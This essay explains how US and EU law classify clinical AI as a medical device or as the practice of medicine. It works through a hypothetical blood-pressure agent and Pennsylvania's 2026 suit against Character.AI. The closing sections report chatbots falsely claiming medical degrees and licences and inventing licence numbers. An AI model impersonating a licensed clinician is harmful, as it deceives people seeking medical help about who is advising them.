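# Medical Device or Medical Practitioner: How Regulators Classify Clinical AI, and What It Implies for AI Agents

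## How medicine regulates products and people

Most countries regulate medical products, such as pacemakers, scanners and increasingly software, under one body of law, and the people who need a licence to treat patients, such as physicians, nurses and pharmacists, under another. Different officials run the two systems, rely on different evidence and impose different sanctions. It used to be clear in most cases which system applied, because the product was a tool and a person decided how to use it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this less clear, because software now reads scans, proposes diagnoses and sometimes acts on the results, as clinicians used to do. Regulators have so far mostly treated this software as a product.

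A *device* is a product with a medical purpose, and the law regulates it through its manufacturer. Software alone can be a device if it meets a statutory test. A *practitioner* is a person licensed to give medical care. The *practice of medicine* is diagnosing, treating or prescribing for patients, which the law reserves for practitioners.

In the United States, a single national regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether most devices that pose more than minimal risk may go on sale. It judges a device against its *intended use*, meaning what the manufacturer says the product is for. A manufacturer whose product resembles one already on the market can use the 510(k) route by showing that the two are similar enough. A new type of device with low or moderate risk goes through the De Novo route, and a high-risk device generally needs premarket approval, the most thorough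 review. The manufacturer remains responsible for the product after it goes on sale.

States regulate medical practitioners. Every state has a Medical Practice Act and a medical board to enforce it, as the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* explains. Volunteer physicians and members of the public, usually appointed by the governor, serve on these boards, and physicians' licence fees fund the work. A board assesses an applicant's training before it grants a licence. It can later investigate complaints about the person's conduct and suspend or revoke the licence. A surgeon who works in a hospital also needs the hospital's permission, because the hospital decides through *credentialing* which procedures each practitioner may perform there.

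### Six points of comparison

| | Device | Practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | The FDA, for the whole country | A state medical board; then each hospital, for particular procedures |
| What the examiner looks at | Evidence that the product is safe and effective for its intended use | The person's training, competence and conduct |
| How wide the permission is | The uses that the FDA cleared or approved | For a physician, all of medicine; for other professions, a narrower scope |
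| How the system treats change | A new use or a significant alteration usually needs a new application | A physician may change field without asking the board |
| How the system records failure | Adverse event reports about the product | Complaints and disciplinary orders against a named person |
| Who pays for harm | The manufacturer, if a defect caused it | The practitioner, usually through an insurer, if the care was negligent |

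The systems differ most in how broad a permission they grant. A US medical licence is undifferentiated, meaning that it is not tied to a specialty. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Position Statement on Practice Drift* (2016) describes it as a privilege to practise "the full breadth of medicine", and adds that physicians may expand, narrow or alter their field as they see fit. The licence allows a psychiatrist to take up cosmetic surgery without filing a new application, though the Federation reminds physicians who change field of their ethical duty to patients. Nurse practitioners and pharmacists have less freedom, because their *scope of practice* sets out which acts their licence permits, for which patients and under what supervision.

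A licence this broad makes sense only if a trained person can be trusted to notice the limits of their own competence. The FDA does not place this trust in device manufacturers, which must submit evidence for each new use. A notable exception is the *predetermined change control plan*, which lists in advance the changes a manufacturer may make without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

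A device therefore starts with a narrow permission that widens as the manufacturer provides evidence, whereas a physician starts with a broad permission that a medical board may narrow after something goes wrong. In October 2026, for example, the Maryland Board of Physicians ended a physician's suspension, imposed at least five years of probation and barred the physician from practising anaesthesia, according to the board's public list.

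Discipline in one state can also restrict a physician's practice in another. Another physician on the Maryland list may not prescribe controlled drugs there until the Iowa board lifts its restriction. DC Health's *Medicine Disciplinary Actions 2026* (2026) lists one revocation and one suspension in the District of Columbia, both based on earlier action in Maryland.

Reports about devices are more numerous and harder to interpret. Manufacturers, importers and facilities that use devices must report certain events to the FDA, while clinicians and patients may do so voluntarily. The FDA's page on surgical robots, *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, warns that these overlapping channels produce duplicates and errors, and that a report alone often cannot show whether the device caused the event. Most reports on surgical robots concern malfunctions such as broken components or image problems,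 generally without injury, but some concern injuries and deaths.

The table simplifies the question of who pays when a patient is harmed. *Product liability* makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product. A malpractice claim depends on whether the practitioner met the *standard of care*, meaning what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. One injury can lead to both kinds of claim, as it has in suits over surgical robots, and the hospital may also be a defendant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021) makes a hospital's governing body legally responsible for the hospital's conduct, but this is a requirement for hospitals in the federal Medicare programme and does not determine who owes a patient damages.

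### The da Vinci robot

Both systems apply when a surgeon operates with the da Vinci, a machine made by Intuitive. The surgeon sits at a console with a three-dimensional view of the operation and controls instruments on mechanical arms, which enter the patient through small incisions. The FDA says such a machine "is not actually a robot", because it cannot operate without direct human control.

The FDA has expanded the machine's permitted uses in steps. Intuitive (2024) announced the first 510(k) clearance of the current model, the da Vinci 5, in March 2024. That clearance did not cover cardiac procedures. In January 2026 the FDA added some of them, including mitral valve repair, according to Intuitive's *Da Vinci 5 Cleared for Cardiac Procedures* (2026). MedTech Dive counted nine cardiac procedures, each limited to instruments without force feedback. The FDA granted another clearance on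 31 July 2026 after a 60-day review. *da Vinci Surgical System, Model IS5000* (2026), a summary of the FDA's record, lists the machine as Class II, or moderate risk.

None of these clearances entitles any particular surgeon to use the machine. The FDA expects manufacturers to run adequate training programmes, but it does not accredit surgeons' training, and it leaves credentials to hospitals. The federal rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) require a hospital's surgical service to set each surgeon's privileges according to competence and to keep a roster of those privileges. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main public insurance programmes, explained in *Requirements for Hospital Medical Staff Privileging* (2004) that a hospital must evaluate every practitioner individually. The federal rules set no number of robotic operations, so hospitals choose their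 own. At Deaconess Hospital, a surgeon needs 20 robotic cases in two years to renew the privilege. A surgeon with fewer than 20 must do one case under observation, and one with fewer than three must restart the credentialing process.

It is doubtful that credentialing works well in robotic surgery. *Training and credentialing in robotic general surgery* (Harris, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found no universally accepted credentialing standard for the field. It also describes a conflict of interest, since hospitals often rely on certification from the company that sells the robot. In this case, the system for regulating practitioners depends on the manufacturer for part of its evidence.

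Neither FDA clearance nor a hospital's count of a surgeon's supervised cases shows whether robotic surgery helps cancer patients live longer. The FDA has cleared surgical robots for operations that are common in cancer patients, such as removal of the prostate, based on 30 days of follow-up. It has not authorised any of them specifically to treat or prevent cancer, and says that their effect on survival and recurrence has not been established. For cervical cancer, some reports link minimally invasive surgery (with or without a robot) to lower long-term survival than open surgery, while others find no significant difference. The case count measures whether a surgeon can handle the robot, and a surgeon may handle it very well in an operation that is worse for the patient.

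### The statute on the practice of medicine

The FDA cannot simply forbid surgeons to use the robot for cancer. Under *Practice of medicine* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code that Congress added in 1997 (21 U.S.C. 396), nothing in the federal food, drug and device statute may limit or interfere with a practitioner's authority "to prescribe or administer any legally marketed device to a patient" for any condition within a legitimate practitioner–patient relationship. Off-label use, meaning use outside the cleared purpose, is therefore a matter for the practitioner, the hospital and the state board.

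The same section preserves much of the FDA's power over the manufacturer. The agency can still restrict a device's sale, distribution and labelling as part of its authorisation, and the section leaves in place the ban on promoting unapproved uses. The FDA has authorised no robot for mastectomies, for example. A surgeon may still use a da Vinci for one, but Intuitive may not market the machine for that operation.

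Even a warning can provoke a dispute over where regulating devices ends and regulating medical practice begins. After the FDA cautioned against robotic cancer surgery, *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* (FDA Law Blog, 2021) accused the agency of policing the practice of medicine on limited evidence. It argued that the FDA should consider only whether the machine is safe and effective for surgery, with perhaps 30 days of follow-up. This seems a weak reading of the statute, because a warning takes no authority away from the surgeon. The complaint has more force as a point about consistency, because if preliminary evidence justifies this warning, it would justify many others.

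Section 396 protects a health care practitioner's authority to use a device. It does not exempt a product from regulation because the product does a physician's work. On a plain reading, if software changed a prescription with no practitioner involved, the section would have no practitioner's authority to protect. People often cite the section more broadly, as barring the FDA from regulating the practice of medicine at all. The Digital Medicine Society, for instance, writes that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine and has said it never will unless federal law changes. The FDA describes its own policy in roughly the same way, but says that it "generally" does not regulate the practice of medicine.

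### The division of work in Europe

The European Union also regulates products and practitioners separately, but through different institutions. Its Medical Device Regulation sets common rules for products in all member states, but no central agency like the FDA reviews most devices. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer hires a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated, to assess the product. The manufacturer then applies the CE mark and may sell the device across the Union. Each member state licenses its own practitioners, though EU law requires states to recognise one another's basic medical qualifications.

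The Regulation also has a rough counterpart to section 396. It does not affect national law on the delivery of medical care, including any rule that only certain professionals may use a given device. Unlike section 396, which protects individual practitioners from the federal regulator, this provision protects each member state's freedom to restrict its own practitioners.

Approval of a product in one jurisdiction does not carry over to another. When US regulators allowed cardiac uses of Intuitive's da Vinci 5 surgical robot, the company was still seeking cardiac approvals in Europe, MedTech Dive reported. Surgeons, by contrast, are chosen locally in Europe as well as in the United States. *Recommendations for a standardised educational program in robot assisted gynaecological surgery*, a European consensus document, assigns governance and the repeated assessment of surgeons to the institutions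 where they work.

Britain, now outside the EU, has its own device regulator and medical register, and it also leaves robotic privileges to hospitals. *Robotic surgery governance structures* (Burke, Devine and colleagues, 2025) searched the international literature for independent guidance on how hospitals should govern robotic surgery and found three documents, all from British or British-Irish bodies. The most detailed, from the Royal College of Surgeons of England, recommends ten supervised cases before a surgeon operates independently (five after a robotic fellowship) and then at least 20 procedures a year. A surgeon who does 12 robotic cases a year would need supervision for the next two under this guidance, but would keep the privilege at Deaconess without further checks.

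### AI agents and the blood-pressure example

In all these arrangements a surgeon is at the console, but an *AI agent* may have nobody in that position. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, often by using other software. Many agents run on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose AI model on which other companies build products. *Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person approving each action. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of autonomy from showing a health risk score to prescribing medication or starting a set of clinical orders.

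The FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks that some agents may be devices and others may not, depending on what they do, and it proposes no separate framework for agents. It would have the manufacturer evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplies the foundation model. None of this is binding yet, because the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, as the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

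The blood-pressure agent is a hypothetical product that illustrates the problem. A company builds it on another firm's foundation model and sells it to a group of clinics, which use it to manage 10,000 patients with high blood pressure. It reads the measurements patients take at home, orders blood tests, adjusts doses and renews prescriptions. It takes about 100,000 actions a month, or ten per patient. A physician approves some of these before they take effect, and the agent carries out the rest alone.

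The clinics would not want a physician to review every action because, at one minute each, reviewing 100,000 actions a month would take nearly 1,700 hours, the full working time of about ten physicians. But even if the agent errs only once in a thousand actions, it makes 100 mistakes a month, including some in dosing.

When a physician reviews and approves a dose change, responsibility is divided much as it is with the da Vinci. The manufacturer is responsible for the product, and a licensed person is responsible for using it on this patient. Actions that the agent takes alone fit this arrangement less well, because the FDA can examine the software but a medical board has no licence to suspend. Some people have proposed licensing AI systems as practitioners. The American Medical Association, the largest association of US physicians, resists the comparison in *Artificial intelligence can augment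 physicians but don't call it doctor*, which distinguishes AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. That distinction is hard to apply to the blood-pressure agent, since the same software may propose one patient's dose to a physician and change another patient's dose by itself.

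## Deciding whether an AI system is a device

US and European law classify software one function at a time, so the question of whether the blood-pressure agent is a device has several answers. A function is a single thing that the product does, such as booking an appointment or changing a dose. In the United States, the classification takes four steps:

1. List everything the product does, and take each function separately.
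2. Ask whether the function has a medical purpose, judging by its intended use.
3. If it has, ask whether Congress has excluded that type of software from the definition of a device.
4. If Congress has not, ask whether the FDA has announced that it will not enforce the device rules against it.

The FDA actively regulates the rest. State law separately determines whether the same act is also unlicensed practice of medicine.

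### Medical purpose and intended use

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device includes any machine or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA's *Step 1*, part of an online questionnaire for software developers, explains that intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The firm's statements, the product's design and the way the firm distributes the product are all evidence of that intent. A label that disclaims medical use therefore helps a manufacturer but does not settle the product's intended use.

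General-purpose products are usually not devices. According to the FDA, an electronic medical textbook with a search box is not a device because it is not offered for assessing a specific patient. Similarly, the agency's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) says that developers generally do not intend foundation models to be devices, but that another company may adapt one into an application that is a device.

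The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five types of software from the definition of a device. Winston & Strawn's *FDA Conforms Regulations to Exclude Certain Software Functions* lists software that supports the administration of a health care facility, encourages a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, serves as electronic patient records, or transfers or displays test results and device data. The exclusion for test results and device data doesn't cover software meant to interpret them. The fifth type, decision-support software, matters most for clinical AI.

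The FDA also has a lenient policy for wellness products. A wearable that estimates blood pressure may qualify, but only if its maker intends it solely for wellness, as the law firm Hooper Lundy notes. An agent that used the same estimates to treat hypertension would fall outside the policy.

### The exclusion for decision-support software

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Act excludes decision-support software that meets all four of these conditions:

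1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system of sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

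The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with small corrections on 29 January. This guidance is not binding, but it is the best available account of how the agency will act. Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return a function to the device category by formal order, if the Secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

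The ban on images and signals keeps most radiology software within the FDA's jurisdiction. Whether vital signs count as medical information or as a pattern depends on how often someone measures them. A single blood-pressure result is medical information, whereas continuous glucose readings form a pattern, and the FDA accepts that there is a continuum between the two. In the FDA's examples, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings is a device because it fails the signal condition. Software that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict hospitalisation for heart failure is also a device, but the FDA faults it only for giving a specific, time-critical output. Daily home readings therefore seem acceptable as an input, but half-hourly readings from a blood-pressure cuff probably would not be.

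The recommendation must also go to a health professional, whom the FDA defines as an individual with a licence, registration or certification to give care. Software that gives patients treatment advice is a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk products of this kind. If one AI agent passes its recommendation to another that acts on it, no licensed individual has received it, so the exclusion presumably does not apply.

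The largest change in January 2026 concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. The FDA's 2022 guidance had treated such software as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 guidance added conditions that were not in the statute. The FDA now says it will exercise *enforcement discretion* when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, which means it does not intend to enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change this policy without new legislation.

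FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) understandably calls this part of the revision "a bit confusing". The guidance still says that software fails the test if it outputs a specific treatment. Yet one example of what the FDA will tolerate is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Physicians can often choose among several reasonable antibiotics, so either the FDA has an unusually clear-cut case in mind or it is interpreting "only one option" loosely.

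Developers should also be careful with the FDA's *Step 6*, which sets out the four conditions as questions. It still lists any risk score for a specific disease as failing the exclusion, but under the 2026 guidance, a single risk score can qualify for enforcement discretion.

### Why independent review matters

The condition on independent review determines whether the FDA relies on the physician to catch the software's errors. Suppose the software shows that it proposes a higher dose because six readings were above target and a named guideline calls for an increase. The physician can then notice that the guideline does not suit a patient with kidney disease. If the screen shows only the new dose, nobody outside the manufacturer has examined the reasoning, and the case for FDA review before the product goes on sale is much stronger.

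The FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, and how they built and tested the algorithm. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and any missing data. These recommendations are demanding. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, and users have the time and training to assess the evidence, but the software is still a device because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the details of the test data, or the variables that drove each recommendation.

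Urgency can prevent independent review even when the software explains its suggestion well. The FDA reasons that *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, grows when a professional has no time to consider anything else. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours therefore fails the requirement for independent review. But an official said at a March 2026 town hall that some predictions about the next 24 hours might still pass (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

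The same official said that software built on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. This condition may be hard to meet, because a language model can write a persuasive rationale that does not reflect how it arrived at its answer. A physician who finds that rationale convincing has not necessarily reviewed the basis of the recommendation. Citations to guidelines and to the patient's data are safer because the physician can check them.

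A more general weakness is that the statute classifies software by what the manufacturer intends it to enable, not by what physicians do with it. A blood-pressure product could provide an excellent explanation with every proposed dose, be sold to clinics that give physicians ten seconds to approve each one, and might still qualify for the exclusion. Because design counts as evidence of intent, the FDA could perhaps treat a feature such as an "approve all" button as a sign of a different intent, but its guidance gives no such example. The agency also has no specific advice on which usability tests would demonstrate independent review, though it may ask for such tests when it doubts a manufacturer's claim.

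### The European test

Article 2 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation explicitly defines software as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment. Regulators judge that intention from the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. Whether software is a device therefore depends more on the manufacturer's own words than it does under US law, although those words include advertising as well as disclaimers.

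European law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for decision support. In the leading case, SNITEM, a French trade association for medical technology, and Philips France challenged French certification rules for software that helps physicians prescribe. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it does not act on the body. The US FDA, by contrast, lists drug interaction alerts among the functions that fall outside the definition of a device, provided that a professional can review their basis.

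The Court decided the case under an earlier directive, but its approach remains in MDCG 2019-11, the EU Medical Device Coordination Group's software guidance, revised in June 2025. Its criteria are whether the software does more than store, transmit or simply search for data, whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and whether its purpose is medical. Like the Court's ruling, it allows a manufacturer to treat a product's modules separately.

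If the software is a device, Rule 11 of the Regulation determines its risk class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if changes in vital signs could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

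The rule fits agents awkwardly because it refers to information that someone uses to make a decision, and the blood-pressure agent sometimes makes the decision itself. A very literal reading would put the autonomous function in class I with "all other software". The legislators cannot have wanted that, and a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on that reading.

The class also determines how much of the EU's AI Act applies. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that an AI system counts as high-risk under the Act's product route when it is a device, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment. Software in class IIa or above meets this condition because a notified body must assess it, but most class I software does not. A 2026 amendment allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already gives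 equivalent protection.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the Regulation that would rewrite Rule 11 and put some software in lower classes. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so a manufacturer should check its progress before relying on the current classes.

### General chatbots

A general chatbot is the clearest case of a product whose actual use differs from its stated purpose. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots. Yet nearly a quarter of language-model users in one survey had used a model for mental health. One researcher told an FDA advisory committee that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Developers usually argue that they sell a general tool and tell users not to treat its answers as medical advice.

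That defence is fairly good under current law. A chatbot that can discuss blood pressure can also discuss tax and gardening, and European law expressly provides that general-purpose software does not become a device because someone uses it in health care. The defence weakens once the developer advertises the chatbot for managing a disease, or adds a feature with no other plausible use. Some advocates want the FDA to oversee chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. This would change the definition itself, replacing a test based on intent with one based on use.

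A company other than the developer can also turn a general model into a device. Khan and Saeed point out that the same foundation model may be subject only to transparency duties when a hospital uses it for administration, yet become regulated device software when it gives advice about a particular patient. The company that gives the system its medical purpose takes on the duties of a high-risk provider under the AI Act. It may struggle to get the documentation it needs from the model's developer, so it should make access to those documents a term of the purchase contract.

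### Influence beyond the stated purpose

Other manufacturers admit that their software has a medical purpose but understate its influence. They may call it informational when its output in effect tells the user what to do. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports the FDA's view, from an August 2026 discussion paper, that an output can direct action even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA makes this point about rating risk, for which it proposes a grid, and not about deciding what is a device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an overlap between the FDA's proposal and the decision-support conditions but warns that the two frameworks do not match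 precisely.

Classification works better when it starts with the software's outputs rather than its label. A developer can collect a realistic sample of outputs and ask what a busy user would do after reading each one. If the user would usually follow the output exactly, it will be hard to defend a claim that the software merely informs.

### Products with mixed functions

Many products combine device and non-device functions. Under section 520(o)(2), the FDA does not regulate the non-device functions as devices, but it may consider how they affect the safety and effectiveness of the device function. This works well when the functions are separate modules. In an agent, however, one foundation model may book the appointment, summarise the notes and choose the dose, so a mistake in the unregulated summarising function can lead directly to a mistake in the regulated dosing function. A developer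 that wants the functions treated separately would do well to build them separately, with distinct permissions and records.

Conversational agents are harder to classify because a conversation with a patient can move from general information to treatment advice. A patient might ask what a blood pressure reading of 150 over 95 means and receive a general explanation. Two messages later, the patient mentions feeling dizzy on a new tablet, and the agent advises skipping tonight's dose. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says that the agency would assess such conversations on the course they could realistically take. Under that approach, a developer should either classify the product by the most directive answer it is likely to give, or restrict what it can say and test whether the restriction holds over a long exchange.

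### Classifying the blood-pressure agent

| Function | United States | European Union | Is the US answer settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays home readings to the clinic | Not a device | Not a device | Yes |
| Books appointments | Not a device | Not a device | Yes |
| Gives a physician a list of treatment options | Not a device, if the physician can review the basis | Device, class IIa or higher | Mostly |
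| Proposes one dose to a physician | Device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules | Device, class IIa or higher | No |
| Changes a dose by itself | Device | Device, probably class IIb | Yes |
| Decides by itself to order a blood test | Probably a device | Probably a device, class IIa or higher | No |
| Decides by itself to renew a prescription | Probably a device | Probably a device, class IIa or higher | No |
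| Warns a physician of a dangerously high reading | Device | Device, class IIa or IIb | Yes |
| Tells a patient to take or skip a dose | Device | Device, class IIa or higher | Yes |

The autonomous dose change is the easiest to classify of the cases that look difficult. Its purpose is treatment, and no professional receives a recommendation or reviews its basis, so the US exclusion cannot apply. In Europe, it seems to belong in class IIb, because a wrong dose could cause a fall or kidney injury. A cautious notified body might argue for class III, because a severe error could kill the patient.

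In the United States, it is less clear whether an agent that makes proposals to a physician is a device. Under FDA guidance, software that matches a patient with current treatment guidelines for hypertension is not a device. If the agent proposes a single dose, however, its maker must argue that no other option would be clinically appropriate. That is often doubtful in hypertension, where a physician might raise the dose, add a second drug or wait for more readings. Offering all three options with reasons would strengthen the maker's legal position and would probably also help the physician.

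Whether software that orders blood tests or renews prescriptions is a device depends on who makes the decision. If a physician has already ordered a test every six months, software that transmits the order is doing clerical work. The answer changes if the agent decides that the patient needs a potassium test now, or that another three months of the same drug is safe. Crowell & Moring reports examples of full autonomy from the FDA's discussion paper which suggest that the agency regards such decisions as device functions, but Covington notes that the paper does not specify which generative AI functions meet the device definition.

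For AI agents in general, the FDA has described only the two ends of the range. Hall Render reports that care coordination, documentation and patient outreach may fall outside the agency's jurisdiction, while controlling another medical device or taking a clinically significant action may fall within it. There are few precedents. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none that used generative AI, although Innolitics counts the UpDoc insulin software as a cleared language-model product.

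A developer who is unsure whether a function is a device can ask the FDA by submitting a 513(g) request, or use the agency's Q-Submission process to discuss how the four conditions apply. For the blood-pressure agent, the request should describe the renewals and blood tests separately and state for each whether a physician has already made the decision.

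## Checking whether an AI system is practising medicine

FDA clearance lets a company sell a device, but it does not license anyone to practise medicine. The maker of the blood-pressure agent could therefore get clearance and still break state law if the agent renews a prescription on its own. For each function, someone has to check whether state law reserves the act for licensed people and, if so, whether a licensed person is actually performing it.

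### How state law defines practice

State definitions of medical practice are broad, and the method used makes little difference. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act describes medicine as an art and science that aims to cure disease and preserve health, with or without drugs. California's ban on unlicensed practice covers anyone who diagnoses, treats or prescribes for an ailment. Pennsylvania's separate law on osteopathic physicians, which FindLaw reproduces, covers people who treat disease "by any other means".

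Medical licensing laws usually forbid both practising medicine without a licence and pretending to have one. Under section 422.10 of Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, nobody except a medical doctor may practise medicine, purport to practise it, use a title such as "physician" to suggest authority to practise, or otherwise claim that authority. Someone who falsely uses such a title can therefore break this section without seeing any patients.

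Legislators wrote medical licensing laws for human beings, since only a person can go through medical training or fear losing a career. Pennsylvania's osteopathic law lets helpers work under a physician's supervision, but it describes them as physician assistants, technicians and other allied medical persons, and software is not a person even though it may do a technician's job. The usual solution is to treat software as an instrument, like a stethoscope, but that works only while a physician is using it.

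In a January 2025 advisory on AI, California's attorney general took the position that only human professionals hold medical licences in the state, as quoted in Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026). The attorney general also told providers not to delegate the practice of medicine to AI, according to a separate Alston & Bird summary. Courts do not have to adopt the attorney general's reading of the law.

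### Control by companies

Many states also bar companies from practising medicine or controlling physicians' clinical decisions, under a doctrine called the *corporate practice of medicine*, though its strictness varies by state. Section 2400 of California's Business and Professions Code applies the ban to corporations and other "artificial legal entities". According to JD Supra's *California Attorney General Issues Warning on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, an AI tool might violate the ban if it interferes with professional judgement about a patient's care.

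The phrase "artificial legal entities" refers to bodies such as companies. Software is not a legal entity, so the doctrine matters because of the company that makes it. If the maker of the blood-pressure agent fixed the dosing rules and the clinics' physicians could not change them, the maker would be controlling treatment, arguably unlawfully, even if a physician signed every prescription. A clinic should insist on control of the treatment protocol and record which physician approved it.

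### Who may issue a prescription

Under a separate federal rule, 21 U.S.C. 353(b), a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", or as a refill that the prescriber has authorised. Dispensing it any other way counts as misbranding, a federal offence. Controlled drugs, which rarely include blood pressure drugs, have further rules.

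The federal statute leaves states to decide which professions may prescribe. This is how nurse practitioners came to prescribe, and some legislators have introduced bills that would add AI systems. Under most states' current licensing laws, software holds no licence and so cannot be the practitioner that section 353(b) requires. Utah has agreed not to enforce some of its own laws against companies in a trial of AI prescribing, but a state cannot waive a federal statute.

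China regulates how a prescription is produced as well as who issues it. In 2022, the National Health Commission and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued trial rules on the supervision of online diagnosis and treatment. The rules require the physician who sees the patient to issue the prescription personally, and they strictly forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. AI software may not impersonate the physician or provide care in the physician's place. Read literally, the ban could cover a prescription that AI drafts and a physician signs. Section 353(b) has no such restriction, because it concerns whose prescription it is, not who drafted it. The Chinese rules apply to online care, however, not to AI in hospitals generally.

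### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot site Character.AI, for practising medicine without a licence. Users write descriptions of characters, and the company's language model plays them in conversation. The site has more than 20 million monthly users, who have created over 18 million characters, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

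A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and, from many results, chose a character called Emilie. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by 17 April. The investigator typed that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

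The chatbot also said it had a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration with Britain's General Medical Council. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189. Pennsylvania has no valid medical licence with that number.

Pennsylvania relies on section 422.10 and on section 422.38, which lets a court order unlicensed practice to stop without proof that it injured anyone. The state is seeking such an order and has not asked for damages. Both sections are part of an ordinary licensing statute that does not mention AI. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) points out that any state with a similarly broad statute could bring a similar suit.

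The same article overstates the complaint by saying that the chatbot claimed authority to prescribe. The investigator asked about an assessment, and the complaint does not allege that the chatbot diagnosed him or prescribed anything. The state's case is based mainly on the title, the claimed licence and the false number.

Character Technologies answers that its characters are fiction. It warns users in disclaimers that the characters are not real people and should not be relied on for professional advice, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Part of the argument, as the law firm Dechert summarises it, is that a user who knows a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

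Reliance would matter more if an injured user were suing for damages. Section 422.38 requires no injury, so Pennsylvania's claim does not fail for lack of a deceived patient. The company has a better argument that an actor who plays a psychiatrist on stage is not claiming a licence, and that a role-playing site is more like a stage than a clinic. But that comparison is weaker if a chatbot gives users a local licence number when they ask for one, which an actor would not usually do. A general notice at the edge of the screen also does less to correct the replies as they become more specific.

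The company might also argue that it isn't liable because a user wrote the Emilie character. A federal statute generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, but courts have yet to settle whether it covers chatbots. This defence seems weaker for the licence number, which the company's model generated, than for the words "Doctor of psychiatry", which were part of the user's persona.

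*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that chatbots on five other sites, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The reporter asked for the numbers and sometimes wrote the description used to create the chatbot doctor. The test therefore shows that these products will give false credentials on request, but it doesn't measure how often they mislead ordinary users.

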